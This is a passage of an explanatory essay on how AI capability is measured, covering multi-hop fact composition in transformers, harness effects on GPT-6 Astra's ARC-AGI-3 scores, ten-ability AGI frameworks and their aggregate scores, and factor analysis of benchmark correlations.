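The failure could result from where the model stores the facts. A transformer processes its layers in a fixed order, so if the fact about Lennon's marriage sits in an earlier layer than the fact about "Imagine", the model identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse. If facts were scattered at random across layers, this would explain failure on about half of all two-hop questions, but the model fails on nearly all of them. Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the first facts in lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still failed.

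Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a more likely cause in a small transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. The model learned every fact separately, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop examples. It could later answer new two-hop questions if it had already used the second fact in a chain, and it consistently failed otherwise. The lower layers identified the bridge correctly in both cases, so the fault lay in the upper layers. When the model learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into output, so this training doesn't teach the upper layers to take a bridge from the lower layers and look up something new about it.

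The most effective remedy was to reuse layers. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four and passed each question through them twice. The second pass used the same parameters that had learned to look up facts, and the model did well on every kind of question, including those it had previously failed. They got a similar improvement by giving the upper layers extra training on single facts, but this required another training stage.

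*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a related limit in models trained on invented biographies of people with friends and enemies. Adding examples that combined facts taught the models to answer new two-hop questions about the people in those examples, but it never helped with people whose facts had appeared only separately. In both studies, the models learned to combine some facts but not facts in general.

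The looped transformer learned the same facts as the original with fewer distinct parameters. Zhang and colleagues changed how the result of one lookup reaches the next, without adding a component for integration.

### Changing the joining while knowledge stays the same

The usual measure of the compositionality gap is weak because a model that gives a fact correctly once may not do so again. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Composition Collapse*, counting a question only if the model gave every fact consistently across several wordings and also answered each sub-question on its own. They call the failures that remained on the combined question residual composition failure.

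The test questions were about historical dates. The simplest asked which of two events came first, using events more than fifty years apart, such as the French Revolution and the first powered flight. Three models of similar size each recalled between 87 and 90 per cent of the separate facts reliably. On the pair questions for which each model had passed both checks, Qwen3-8B failed none of 17, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19. The samples are small, and the difference between the two Qwen models could easily be chance, but DeepHermes-3 clearly had trouble using dates it knew.

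The models also differ in design and training data, so Yu and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, training it in several ways on questions that combined two or four facts. Rewarding correct final answers reduced residual failures on four-fact questions from 69.8 to 24.5 per cent, while training the model to imitate worked solutions raised them to 76.9 per cent. In both cases, the model's reliability on separate facts changed by less than three points. Integration therefore meets one of the tests for a formal component, since it can change a great deal while knowledge hardly changes.

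The improvement was fairly narrow, though. Training on questions with two and four facts barely helped with eight-fact questions, where failures fell only from 81.1 to 74.2 per cent. Longer training that included eight-fact questions reduced failures to 36.0 per cent. This looks more like a learned method for questions of a certain length than an increase in an ingredient called integration, and Ruis and colleagues would presumably call such a method procedural knowledge.

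Longer reasoning also closed much of the gap. In the main tests the models could write at most four sentences of reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write a long chain of thought, it corrected 23 of 32 failures. Questions about which events came after a given one still had a failure rate of 53 per cent, so more compute doesn't fix every kind of integration failure.

Supplying the facts in the question helped less than one might expect. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B invented facts about kinship, position and quantity, and looked only at the 36 cases in which it answered every sub-question correctly. They report a failure rate of 88.9 per cent on the combined questions, though their breakdown by task gives 78 per cent. By either figure, the model usually failed to combine facts that it had been given and could use individually.

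All of these models are small. A September 2026 set of tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, described in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, suggests that the limits on joining facts without written steps are changing quickly. The model had to answer immediately, and the records show no hidden reasoning. It answered all 1,000 questions correctly on a task of chained look-ups, including chains of ten. The task is grouped with abstract reasoning, not factual knowledge, and tests of this kind normally supply the links in the question. If this one does, the perfect score shows that Astra can follow a long chain without written steps, but not that it can join ten facts from memory. Astra solved only 31 per cent of the sudoku puzzles.

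Compute is again part of what limits Astra in these tests. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to each competition mathematics question raised its score from 77 to about 89 per cent. The numbers are irrelevant to the problems, so the likely explanation is that processing them gave the model more computation to use on each answer. An apparent failure of integration inside a model can therefore be a shortage of compute.

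### One model in two harnesses

The clearest recent evidence about integration around a model comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, an organisation whose tests grew out of Chollet's work on measuring intelligence. The player explores unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how efficiently the player uses its actions compared with people.

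ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model write notes and carry them forward. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of dropping its oldest parts. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons. The table gives the scores in per cent and the difference in points.

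| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9, differ by 37 points, but each is the best result from its harness, and they come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the difference ranges from about 36 points to more than 80.

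ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison between models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. It also thinks a future system with human-level generality should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. When OpenAI first published results from its own setup in July, ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

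*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the generic harness removed something OpenAI's models depend on. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in its products. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

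Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. A buyer choosing a finished product should care about the second harness, while someone asking which company has the better model needs the same conditions for every company. Neither harness reproduces the conditions for the human players. The players kept their memories between moves without help, but had no notepad.

Mixing the two harnesses in one comparison is plainly a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison did this, setting Astra's 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter against Sol's 7.8 per cent in the Standard harness. TNW admitted that it had printed the comparison too. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

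### What the 37 points can be credited to

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which credits the whole score to the model, while TNW's headline credits the harness. The parameters were the same in both runs, so the harness made the difference between them. But a harness can't play a game on its own, and similar settings took Sol only to 38.3 per cent, well below Astra's score without them. The sets of games weren't identical, so the exact sizes of the gains aren't comparable, but the harness evidently helps some models more than others.

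The table can't show how good the Provider Adapter is either, because nearly all of the adapter's scores are close to 100. The differences between the two harnesses mostly reflect how badly the Standard runs went. On harder games, the gap might be larger or smaller.

The adapter also changes more than one thing, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives a score with only retained reasoning or only compaction switched on. In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort is set to "none", so there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, yet the adapter still adds 61.5 points. This suggests that either compaction produces much of the gain or the "none" setting doesn't switch reasoning off completely.

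Even with this settled, the gain would fit under several headings on the informal list. It could count as knowledge, because retained reasoning gives the model information about the game that it would otherwise lose. It is also a matter of compute, because the model avoids repeating work. ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens across the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses. And it is clearly integration, because the adapter connects a model to a record of its own past thinking. These are three descriptions of one change, so adding them up would count the same points three times.

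The effect also appears outside OpenAI. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. A player who wastes many actions can clear every level and still score below 100 per cent, but the improvement is large.

### Whether an integrator needs an integrator

A short argument seems to show that integration can't belong on a list of components at all.

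1. How well a system performs depends on how well its components work together.
2. Whatever makes components work together is a further component.
3. So integration is a component, alongside knowledge, reasoning and compute.
4. But then performance depends on how well these four work together. By premise 2, that takes a fifth component, which must work with the other four, and so on without end.

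Some systems work, and no system has an endless supply of components, so one of the premises must be false. Premise 1 is hard to reject, so the argument's conclusion is that premise 2 is false and integration is a relation between components. Similarly, the distance between two towns is a relation between them rather than another town, and "rat" and "tar" differ only in the order of their letters.

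If integration is a relation between components, a system's integration can be stated only for particular components and a particular task. A relation can still be precise and measurable, as distance is when given in metres.

The obvious reply is that some parts do the connecting themselves, and engineers treat them like any other part. A company can hire a coordinator, and a harness can include a memory store. Glue holds two boards together without needing more glue to attach it to them, so the regress never starts. Premise 2 is wrong only in claiming that every case of working together needs an extra part.

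The reply is right about mechanisms, but that doesn't make integration a separate component, because what a mechanism achieves depends on what it connects. A coordinator who is excellent with one team may be useless with another. Astra and Sol got very different scores with similar memory settings, and Balesni and colleagues found that a model that couldn't combine two invented facts could combine an invented fact with a real one.

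An integrating mechanism is a part that a developer can add or remove, such as a memory store or a second pass through the same layers. The degree of integration is a relation between parts, and it can change when any of them changes. In Ashby's table of which variables influence which, a memory store would have its own row and column, while the degree of integration would lie in the entries where that row and column meet those of the other parts. The four-part list has one word for both, so "improve integration" may be advice to add a mechanism or may only express a wish that the system worked better.

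### Integration as what is left over

Researchers rarely observe the degree of integration directly. They usually predict a system's performance from its components and attribute any shortfall to poor integration, which makes integration a residual, like algorithmic progress. Yu and colleagues' work shows that such a shortfall can have several other causes. When they checked each fact only once, as earlier studies had done, the apparent failure of composition was between 2.5 and 9.8 points higher, depending on the model, because some of the failures came from unreliable knowledge. They reviewed 251 of the remaining failures and judged that 28 per cent were problems of scoring or format, in which the model's reasoning was substantially correct. Most of Qwen3-8B's failures disappeared when it could reason for longer. Accounting better for knowledge, scoring and compute reduced the residual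 each time, and what remains may not have a single cause.

Inferences from whole benchmarks are weaker still. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) compared systems on successive ARC-AGI benchmarks. They report that scores fell by a factor of two to three between the first and the second for every type of system, and conclude that AI has fundamental limitations in combining what it has learned. But a drop from one test to another shows only that the later test is harder, and their own figures for the model Opus 4.6 fall only from 93.0 to 68.8 per cent. The third benchmark is also a different kind of test, in which players have to explore and find the goal for themselves. Vahdati and colleagues gave a best score of 13 per cent on it, from a preview version with six games. Seven months after their survey's cut-off, Astra had passed 60 per cent on the full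 benchmark in the Standard harness, which makes it hard to argue that the earlier score reflected a fundamental limit.

Total scores that penalise uneven abilities do not measure integration either. They use only the component scores, so two systems with the same component scores would get the same total even if their parts worked together differently.

Better evidence comes from changing one connection while keeping as much else as possible the same. Balesni and colleagues did this by moving two invented facts into one training document, and ARC Prize did it by running one model in two harnesses. Each comparison measures the effect of one connection on one model's performance at one task. That is enough for an engineer to decide whether to switch on a memory setting, but it doesn't provide a total for "integration" to report alongside a count of arithmetic operations.

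## Lists of cognitive abilities and the single scores made from them

Knowledge, reasoning and integration have no agreed units, but psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century without them. Some AI researchers have therefore borrowed psychology's lists of abilities and its tests. Two recent lists, with ten items each, are meant to show how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do the full range of mental work that people can.

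### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from correlations between people's test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100, divided among narrower skills. The table shows the points for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

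| Ability | What the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
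| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained, 12 are for handling images and sound (ten under visual and auditory processing, two under working memory). Another seven are for on-the-spot reasoning. It gained nothing on storage, retrieval or speed. Because much of the gain came from handling images and sound, a reader who saw only the totals might wrongly conclude that the model had become twice as intelligent.

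Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample questions rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. This lets the framework outlast any particular dataset, but two careful graders may give the same model different total scores.

The theory's long record with people supports less of this framework than it might seem to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which is older than the dispute about AGI, from later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines and weight the results. It considers the fixed list a strength because a developer can't pass by choosing the abilities its system is good at. But some later decisions also shaped the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that one standard version of the theory has 16 broad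 abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They also split long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability in that version, into two. With equal weights, this doubles long-term memory's share of the total.

### Ten faculties and a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists ten cognitive faculties, drawing on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as mental testing. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing habits). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several basic faculties at once.

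The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, which they keep private so that developers can't train on them. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they make a profile showing what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 620 out of 1,000 people on the memory tasks is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

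A percentile ranks a person against the sample, so the person in the middle is at the 50th percentile by definition, whereas 100 points on the other framework means mastery of everything tested. Fewer than half of people are above the middle on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, the share would be one in 1,024, but the real share is larger because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

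Burnell and colleagues show profiles of imaginary systems because many of the tests do not exist yet. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google saw the largest gaps in these five abilities, which make up half the list. The website for the other framework, by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The zero for long-term storage therefore applies to a 2025 model, and neither framework seems to have a published score for any model from 2026.

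The table compares the two lists and gives the nearest item on the informal list of knowledge, reasoning, compute and integration.

| Subject | Ten abilities | Ten faculties | Nearest informal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | General knowledge | Part of memory | Knowledge |
| Reading, writing and mathematics | Two abilities | Spread over perception, generation, reasoning and problem solving | Knowledge and reasoning |
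| Long-term memory | Two abilities, storage and retrieval | Memory, with acquisition under learning | Knowledge |
| Unfamiliar problems | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning and problem solving | Reasoning |
| Working memory | One ability | Part of executive functions | Integration, loosely |
| Using several abilities together | No heading | Problem solving and social cognition | Integration |
| Attention | No heading | One faculty | None |
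| Knowing one's own limits | Only as not making up facts | Metacognition | None |
| Sight and hearing | Two abilities | Perception | None |
| Physical action | Omitted, except moving a pointer | Part of generation | None |
| Speed | One ability | Outside the list, for separate measurement | Compute, loosely |

Neither list measures compute. Speed scores reflect elapsed time, which also depends on the hardware and the network, so Burnell and colleagues left speed off their list. Using more compute to think for longer may raise a model's reasoning score but lower its speed score.

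Mathematics doesn't fit neatly under either knowledge or reasoning. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* counts it as crystallized ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced problems also need on-the-spot reasoning. Their website groups the ten abilities under acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. Only acquired knowledge closely matches an item on the informal list.

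Tests of the composite faculties come closest to measuring integration, but a system that did well on all eight basic faculties and badly on problem solving might lack only specialised knowledge that the basic tests missed.

### The same question by another route

A test isolates an ability in people because people have few other ways to pass it. One item in *A Definition of AGI* requires the test-taker to append 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse the list. Someone who hears the question has to remember the numbers, but a language model has them in its input the whole time, like a person with the list on paper. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory in text, which may show only that they can copy accurately from their input.

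A low score on one ability can also mislead about others. GPT-4 scored zero for recognising letters, where a typical question asks which letter is missing from "do_r", but got full marks for writing. An adult who couldn't answer that question would probably be unable to read, let alone write an essay. In people, the simple skill is a step toward the complex one, so a low score on the first predicts a low score on the second. This doesn't hold for GPT-4, which receives text as tokens and so can handle whole words well while having trouble with the letters inside them.

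Tools can also let a system do well on a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a history question intended to test memory, which a system can answer by searching the internet. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a small model that won a contest on the exploration games by writing and running programs, which is not how people play them. A long context window can similarly substitute for long-term memory.

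Evaluators can forbid or allow these routes. Forbidding them makes the test cleaner, but the tested system may be one that nobody uses. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools and give human test-takers the same tools. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

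These lists and scores raise a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is named after. The name of an ability often implies something about how someone reaches an answer. Burnell and colleagues say that their list concerns what a system can do, whatever its method, but they also say that automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count as reasoning. A score can't establish whether an answer came from pattern matching, because it doesn't show the method used. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* goes beyond scores and draws on 160 game replays and the models' written reasoning. These records show in more detail where a model went wrong, but its written reasoning may not fully explain how it chose a move.

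### One number from ten

Combining the ten scores into a total requires choosing weights. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten equally to favour breadth, and that other schemes could be reasonable. In their total, transcribing speech is worth four points, as many as induction and twice as many as deduction.

Adding also lets a strength make up for any weakness. The adjustable rule in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* is the generalized mean. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p,

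Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 its value approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is 18 for the earlier example of scores of 90 and 10. As p goes to minus infinity, the value approaches the lowest score.

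The paper calculates the mean for every p from 1 to −1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve. All figures are percentages.

| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 starts at 58 here instead of 57 because the paper used a profile with one more point for working memory. Its fall to 24 per cent is meant to show how uneven the model's abilities are. But the 16 per cent in the middle of the row looks odd, because GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage and any product that includes that score is also zero.

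The paper gets a positive number by replacing every zero with a floor of one in a million, which it describes as a minimal detectable competence. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to

0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.00907

Multiplying this by the floor and taking the tenth root gives the geometric mean. The mean changes a great deal with the floor, and GPT-5's test results don't determine what the floor should be.

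| Floor, as a share of full marks | Geometric mean for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| No floor | 0% |
| One in 100 million | 10% |
| One in a million | 16% |
| One in a thousand | 31% |
| One in a hundred | 39% |

The second row shows the result of applying the paper's main formula literally, with scores on a scale of 0 to 100 but still a floor of one millionth. The published figure of 16 per cent matches the result on the 0-to-1 scale in the paper's appendix.

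A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero for storage would have a geometric mean of 25 per cent with the original floor. Perfecting those nine abilities would therefore raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 25 per cent, while changing the floor to one in a thousand raises it to 31 per cent without any change to the model. Averaging over the range of exponents reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since the same change of floor raises GPT-5's overall score from 24 to about 29 per cent.

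The result also depends on how the list divides abilities. Suppose we recombine storage and retrieval, as in the version of the theory with 16 abilities, and give the combined ability the average of its two scores, 20 per cent. The list then has nine abilities and no zeros. GPT-5's ordinary average rises only from 58 to 62 per cent, but its geometric mean rises from 16 to 55 per cent. Under a strict rule like the geometric mean, a complete failure lowers the overall score heavily, so the score depends a lot on whether that failure is listed separately or averaged with a partial success.

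*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* supports its measure by noting that a version of GPT-5 scored about 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak evidence, because the benchmark and the paper's measure use unrelated scales, and an easier or harder set of puzzles would have favoured a different exponent. The paper's objection to the ordinary average doesn't depend on this match, though. The ordinary average hides a system's inability to retain anything new, which better mathematics scores won't fix.

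### Abilities that keep one another going

*From Checklists to Clusters* (October 2025) argues that no list of abilities is enough to define general intelligence, however the scores are combined. It treats general intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a concept philosophers of science apply to biological species. Members of a species share many traits, with exceptions and borderline cases, because mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together. On this view, intelligence is a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that sustain them. For example, when stress impairs someone's working memory, they can compensate by directing their attention more carefully and relying on what they already know.

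The first of two recommendations is to give more weight to abilities that others depend on. The paper offers illustrative weights, based partly on human test data, that range from 14 per cent for reasoning to 6 per cent for speed. Long-term storage gets only 7 per cent, less than it would under equal weights, although the paper calls the ability to retain new information part of what general intelligence is. These weights raise the total for GPT-5, a system without memory, from 57 to about 64, even though the paper began by objecting to high scores for such systems.

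The second recommendation is to test whether abilities last. In one proposed test, an evaluator teaches a model something, checks that the model has learned it, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. If the model scores 0.8 at first and then 0.4, 0.2 and 0, it has kept a half, a quarter and none of what it learned, so its retention score is 0.25. Other tests would measure whether the model's pattern of strengths stays the same when conditions change, and whether it makes fewer errors with repeated attempts.

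The retention test is a good idea because it separates learning from having the lesson in the context window. Applying delays to everything else makes less sense for a machine. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical model whose reasoning score falls from 70 to 30 per cent overnight. A person may be tired or out of practice the next day, but a model with fixed parameters starts each new session in the same state. Its score should change only by chance, unless material in the context helped it on the first test.

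The paper predicts that models with poor retention will lose more of their reasoning performance after three days than models with good retention, and says that its account of how retention and reasoning are related would be wrong if this prediction failed. Current models with fixed parameters seem likely to provide a counterexample. The paper reports no experiments, so its other predictions, such as that stable systems will do better in everyday use, remain open.

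Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the case against a single total. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest part, which fits badly with a score that adds the parts up. They warn that a system with 90 points overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

Each of a profile's ten entries is also a total, so a profile doesn't avoid the problem of combining scores. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and inferring what others think with half marks for induction and none for adapting to unstated rules. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* takes the geometric mean of these five results in its appendix, which lowers the score from 70 per cent to 19 per cent if the skills keep their original weights and to 5 per cent if they count equally. Both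 figures again depend on the floor.

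## What correlations between benchmark scores reveal about components

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from a theory about people, and AI systems may not differ from one another in the same ways. Researchers can instead look for components in the benchmark scores of AI systems. If systems that did well on one knowledge test also did well on other knowledge tests, but not especially well on reasoning tests, that would be some evidence that knowledge and reasoning are separate components. The standard way to look for such groupings is factor analysis, which grew out of work by the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on the others, and he proposed a single general ability to explain this.

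### From a table of scores to loadings

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each test. Suppose four models score 40, 40, 60 and 60 on one test, and 30, 50, 50 and 70 on another. To put the tests on the same scale, a researcher subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. The columns become −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41. The correlation is the average product of each model's two standardised scores:

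(1.41 + 0 + 0 + 1.41) ÷ 4 = 0.71

A factor model explains such correlations by dividing each score into a part that depends on something the tests share and a part peculiar to one test. With a single factor,

standardised score = loading × factor + remainder

The factor is an unobserved number for each model, and a test's loading is how strongly its scores reflect that number. If the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Three tests that correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56 therefore have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (its squared standard deviation) that the factor accounts for, here 81, 64 and 49 per cent. With more tests, the products rarely match every correlation, so a computer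 finds the loadings that come closest.

Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of test scores that has the most variance, including variance specific to single tests. The amount of variance that a component accounts for is its eigenvalue. Twelve standardised tests have a total variance of 12, so a component with an eigenvalue of 9.53 accounts for 79 per cent of the total. Some studies report shares of the total variance and others report shares of only the variance that tests have in common, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

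### One set of correlations, three descriptions

Suppose a researcher has two knowledge tests and two reasoning tests, and finds two uncorrelated factors. The table gives two possible sets of loadings.

| | Knowledge factor | Reasoning factor | or: General factor | Contrast factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knowledge test | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.707 | +0.424 |
| Each reasoning test | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.707 | −0.424 |

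With two uncorrelated factors, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. The knowledge and reasoning factors imply these correlations:

within a pair: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

across pairs: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The general and contrast factors imply the same ones:

within a pair: 0.707² + 0.424² = 0.50 + 0.18 = 0.68

across pairs: 0.707² − 0.424² = 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32

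These correlations cannot show whether models have separate stores of knowledge and reasoning, or one general ability and a tendency to be better at one kind of test, because both descriptions fit them equally well. Statisticians call switching from one set of loadings to the other a rotation, because it turns the axes of a graph (here by 45 degrees) while the points stay still. A surveyor can similarly record a town's position by its distances north and east of a landmark, or by its distances north-east and north-west.

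A third description also fits if the factors are allowed to correlate. Each test loads 0.825 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.47. The correlation between two tests is then 0.825², or 0.68, within a pair and 0.68 × 0.47, or 0.32, across pairs.

Researchers usually choose the rotation that makes the loadings easiest to read, which is reasonable but isn't evidence of how a model works internally. The choice also affects how dominant the largest factor looks. In this example, the general factor accounts for 74 per cent of the variance the tests share under one rotation, while the knowledge factor accounts for exactly 50 per cent under another.

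### Correlation without a common ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can all correlate even if no general ability underlies them. Suppose each model has 100 elements, such as particular facts and tricks, and a model's strength in one is unrelated to its strength in any other. Each test score is the sum of a model's strengths in 50 elements picked at random for that test. Any two tests share about 25 elements, half of each test's total, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. The overlap varies by chance, but most of the correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

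The first component of twelve such tests would explain about 54 per cent of the total variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives 40 to 60 per cent as typical of human test batteries, so a set of unrelated elements can reproduce the figure that Spearman's followers attribute to general intelligence. The AI benchmarks in the same paper have an average correlation of 0.82, which would require each test to draw on 82 of the 100 elements. That is a lot of overlap, but benchmarks do share many demands, such as reading English and following instructions.

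Psychologists have proposed other explanations that don't need a general ability. According to mutualism, abilities begin unrelated and then strengthen one another, as when reading widens a child's vocabulary and a wider vocabulary makes reading easier. According to process overlap theory, each test uses several mental processes, and many different tests share some of these, such as the control of attention. In both theories, as in Thomson's, the general factor summarizes scores but is not a single capacity that causes them.

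Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) compares intelligence to physical strength. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, so "strength" is a useful word, although it names no single thing in the body. The essay puts the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, at 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands at 0.76. The word would be useless if such correlations were zero, and it helps little in comparing a boxer with a bodybuilder, who are strong in different ways.

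The comparison also suggests that a general factor in AI might reflect compute and training data. These may raise scores on most benchmarks without being a general ability, just as steroids strengthen every muscle without being a kind of strength.

### Release date and model size

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most recent large analysis. It uses data from a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, covering twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one reasoning setting. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the total variance.

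Two things that grow with time will correlate even if otherwise unrelated, as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies do. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a straight-line trend in release date explains between 47 per cent (GSM8K, school arithmetic problems) and 72 per cent (GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions) of the variation in benchmark scores. The shared trend alone would make those two benchmarks correlate at about 0.58. Removing the trend from five benchmarks reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 per cent, so a strong general factor remains after accounting for release date.

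Zhu made the same adjustment. Release date explained about half of the variation in the largest of three factors, and removing its effect reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance, and its 95 per cent interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop. With one entry for each model instead of one for each setting, the drop was 24 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. Zhu warns that the adjustment removes real progress, since later models have newer data, algorithms and training.

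Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used scores from 4,395 models on 19 kinds of short puzzle, such as counting objects and detecting sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72 per cent of the common variance, and the number of parameters explained 47 per cent of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. When he rescaled the scores and added model size to the analysis, he found three factors instead of a single dominant one, accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

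But rescaling the scores without adding size gave almost the same result, 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the size term can't have broken up the dominant factor. The rescaling stretches differences near the top and bottom of each test. A similar rescaling by Zhu had the opposite effect, raising the largest factor's share from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent. Rotation may explain part of this disagreement, because Kearns let his factors correlate, while Zhu calculated the shares before rotating.

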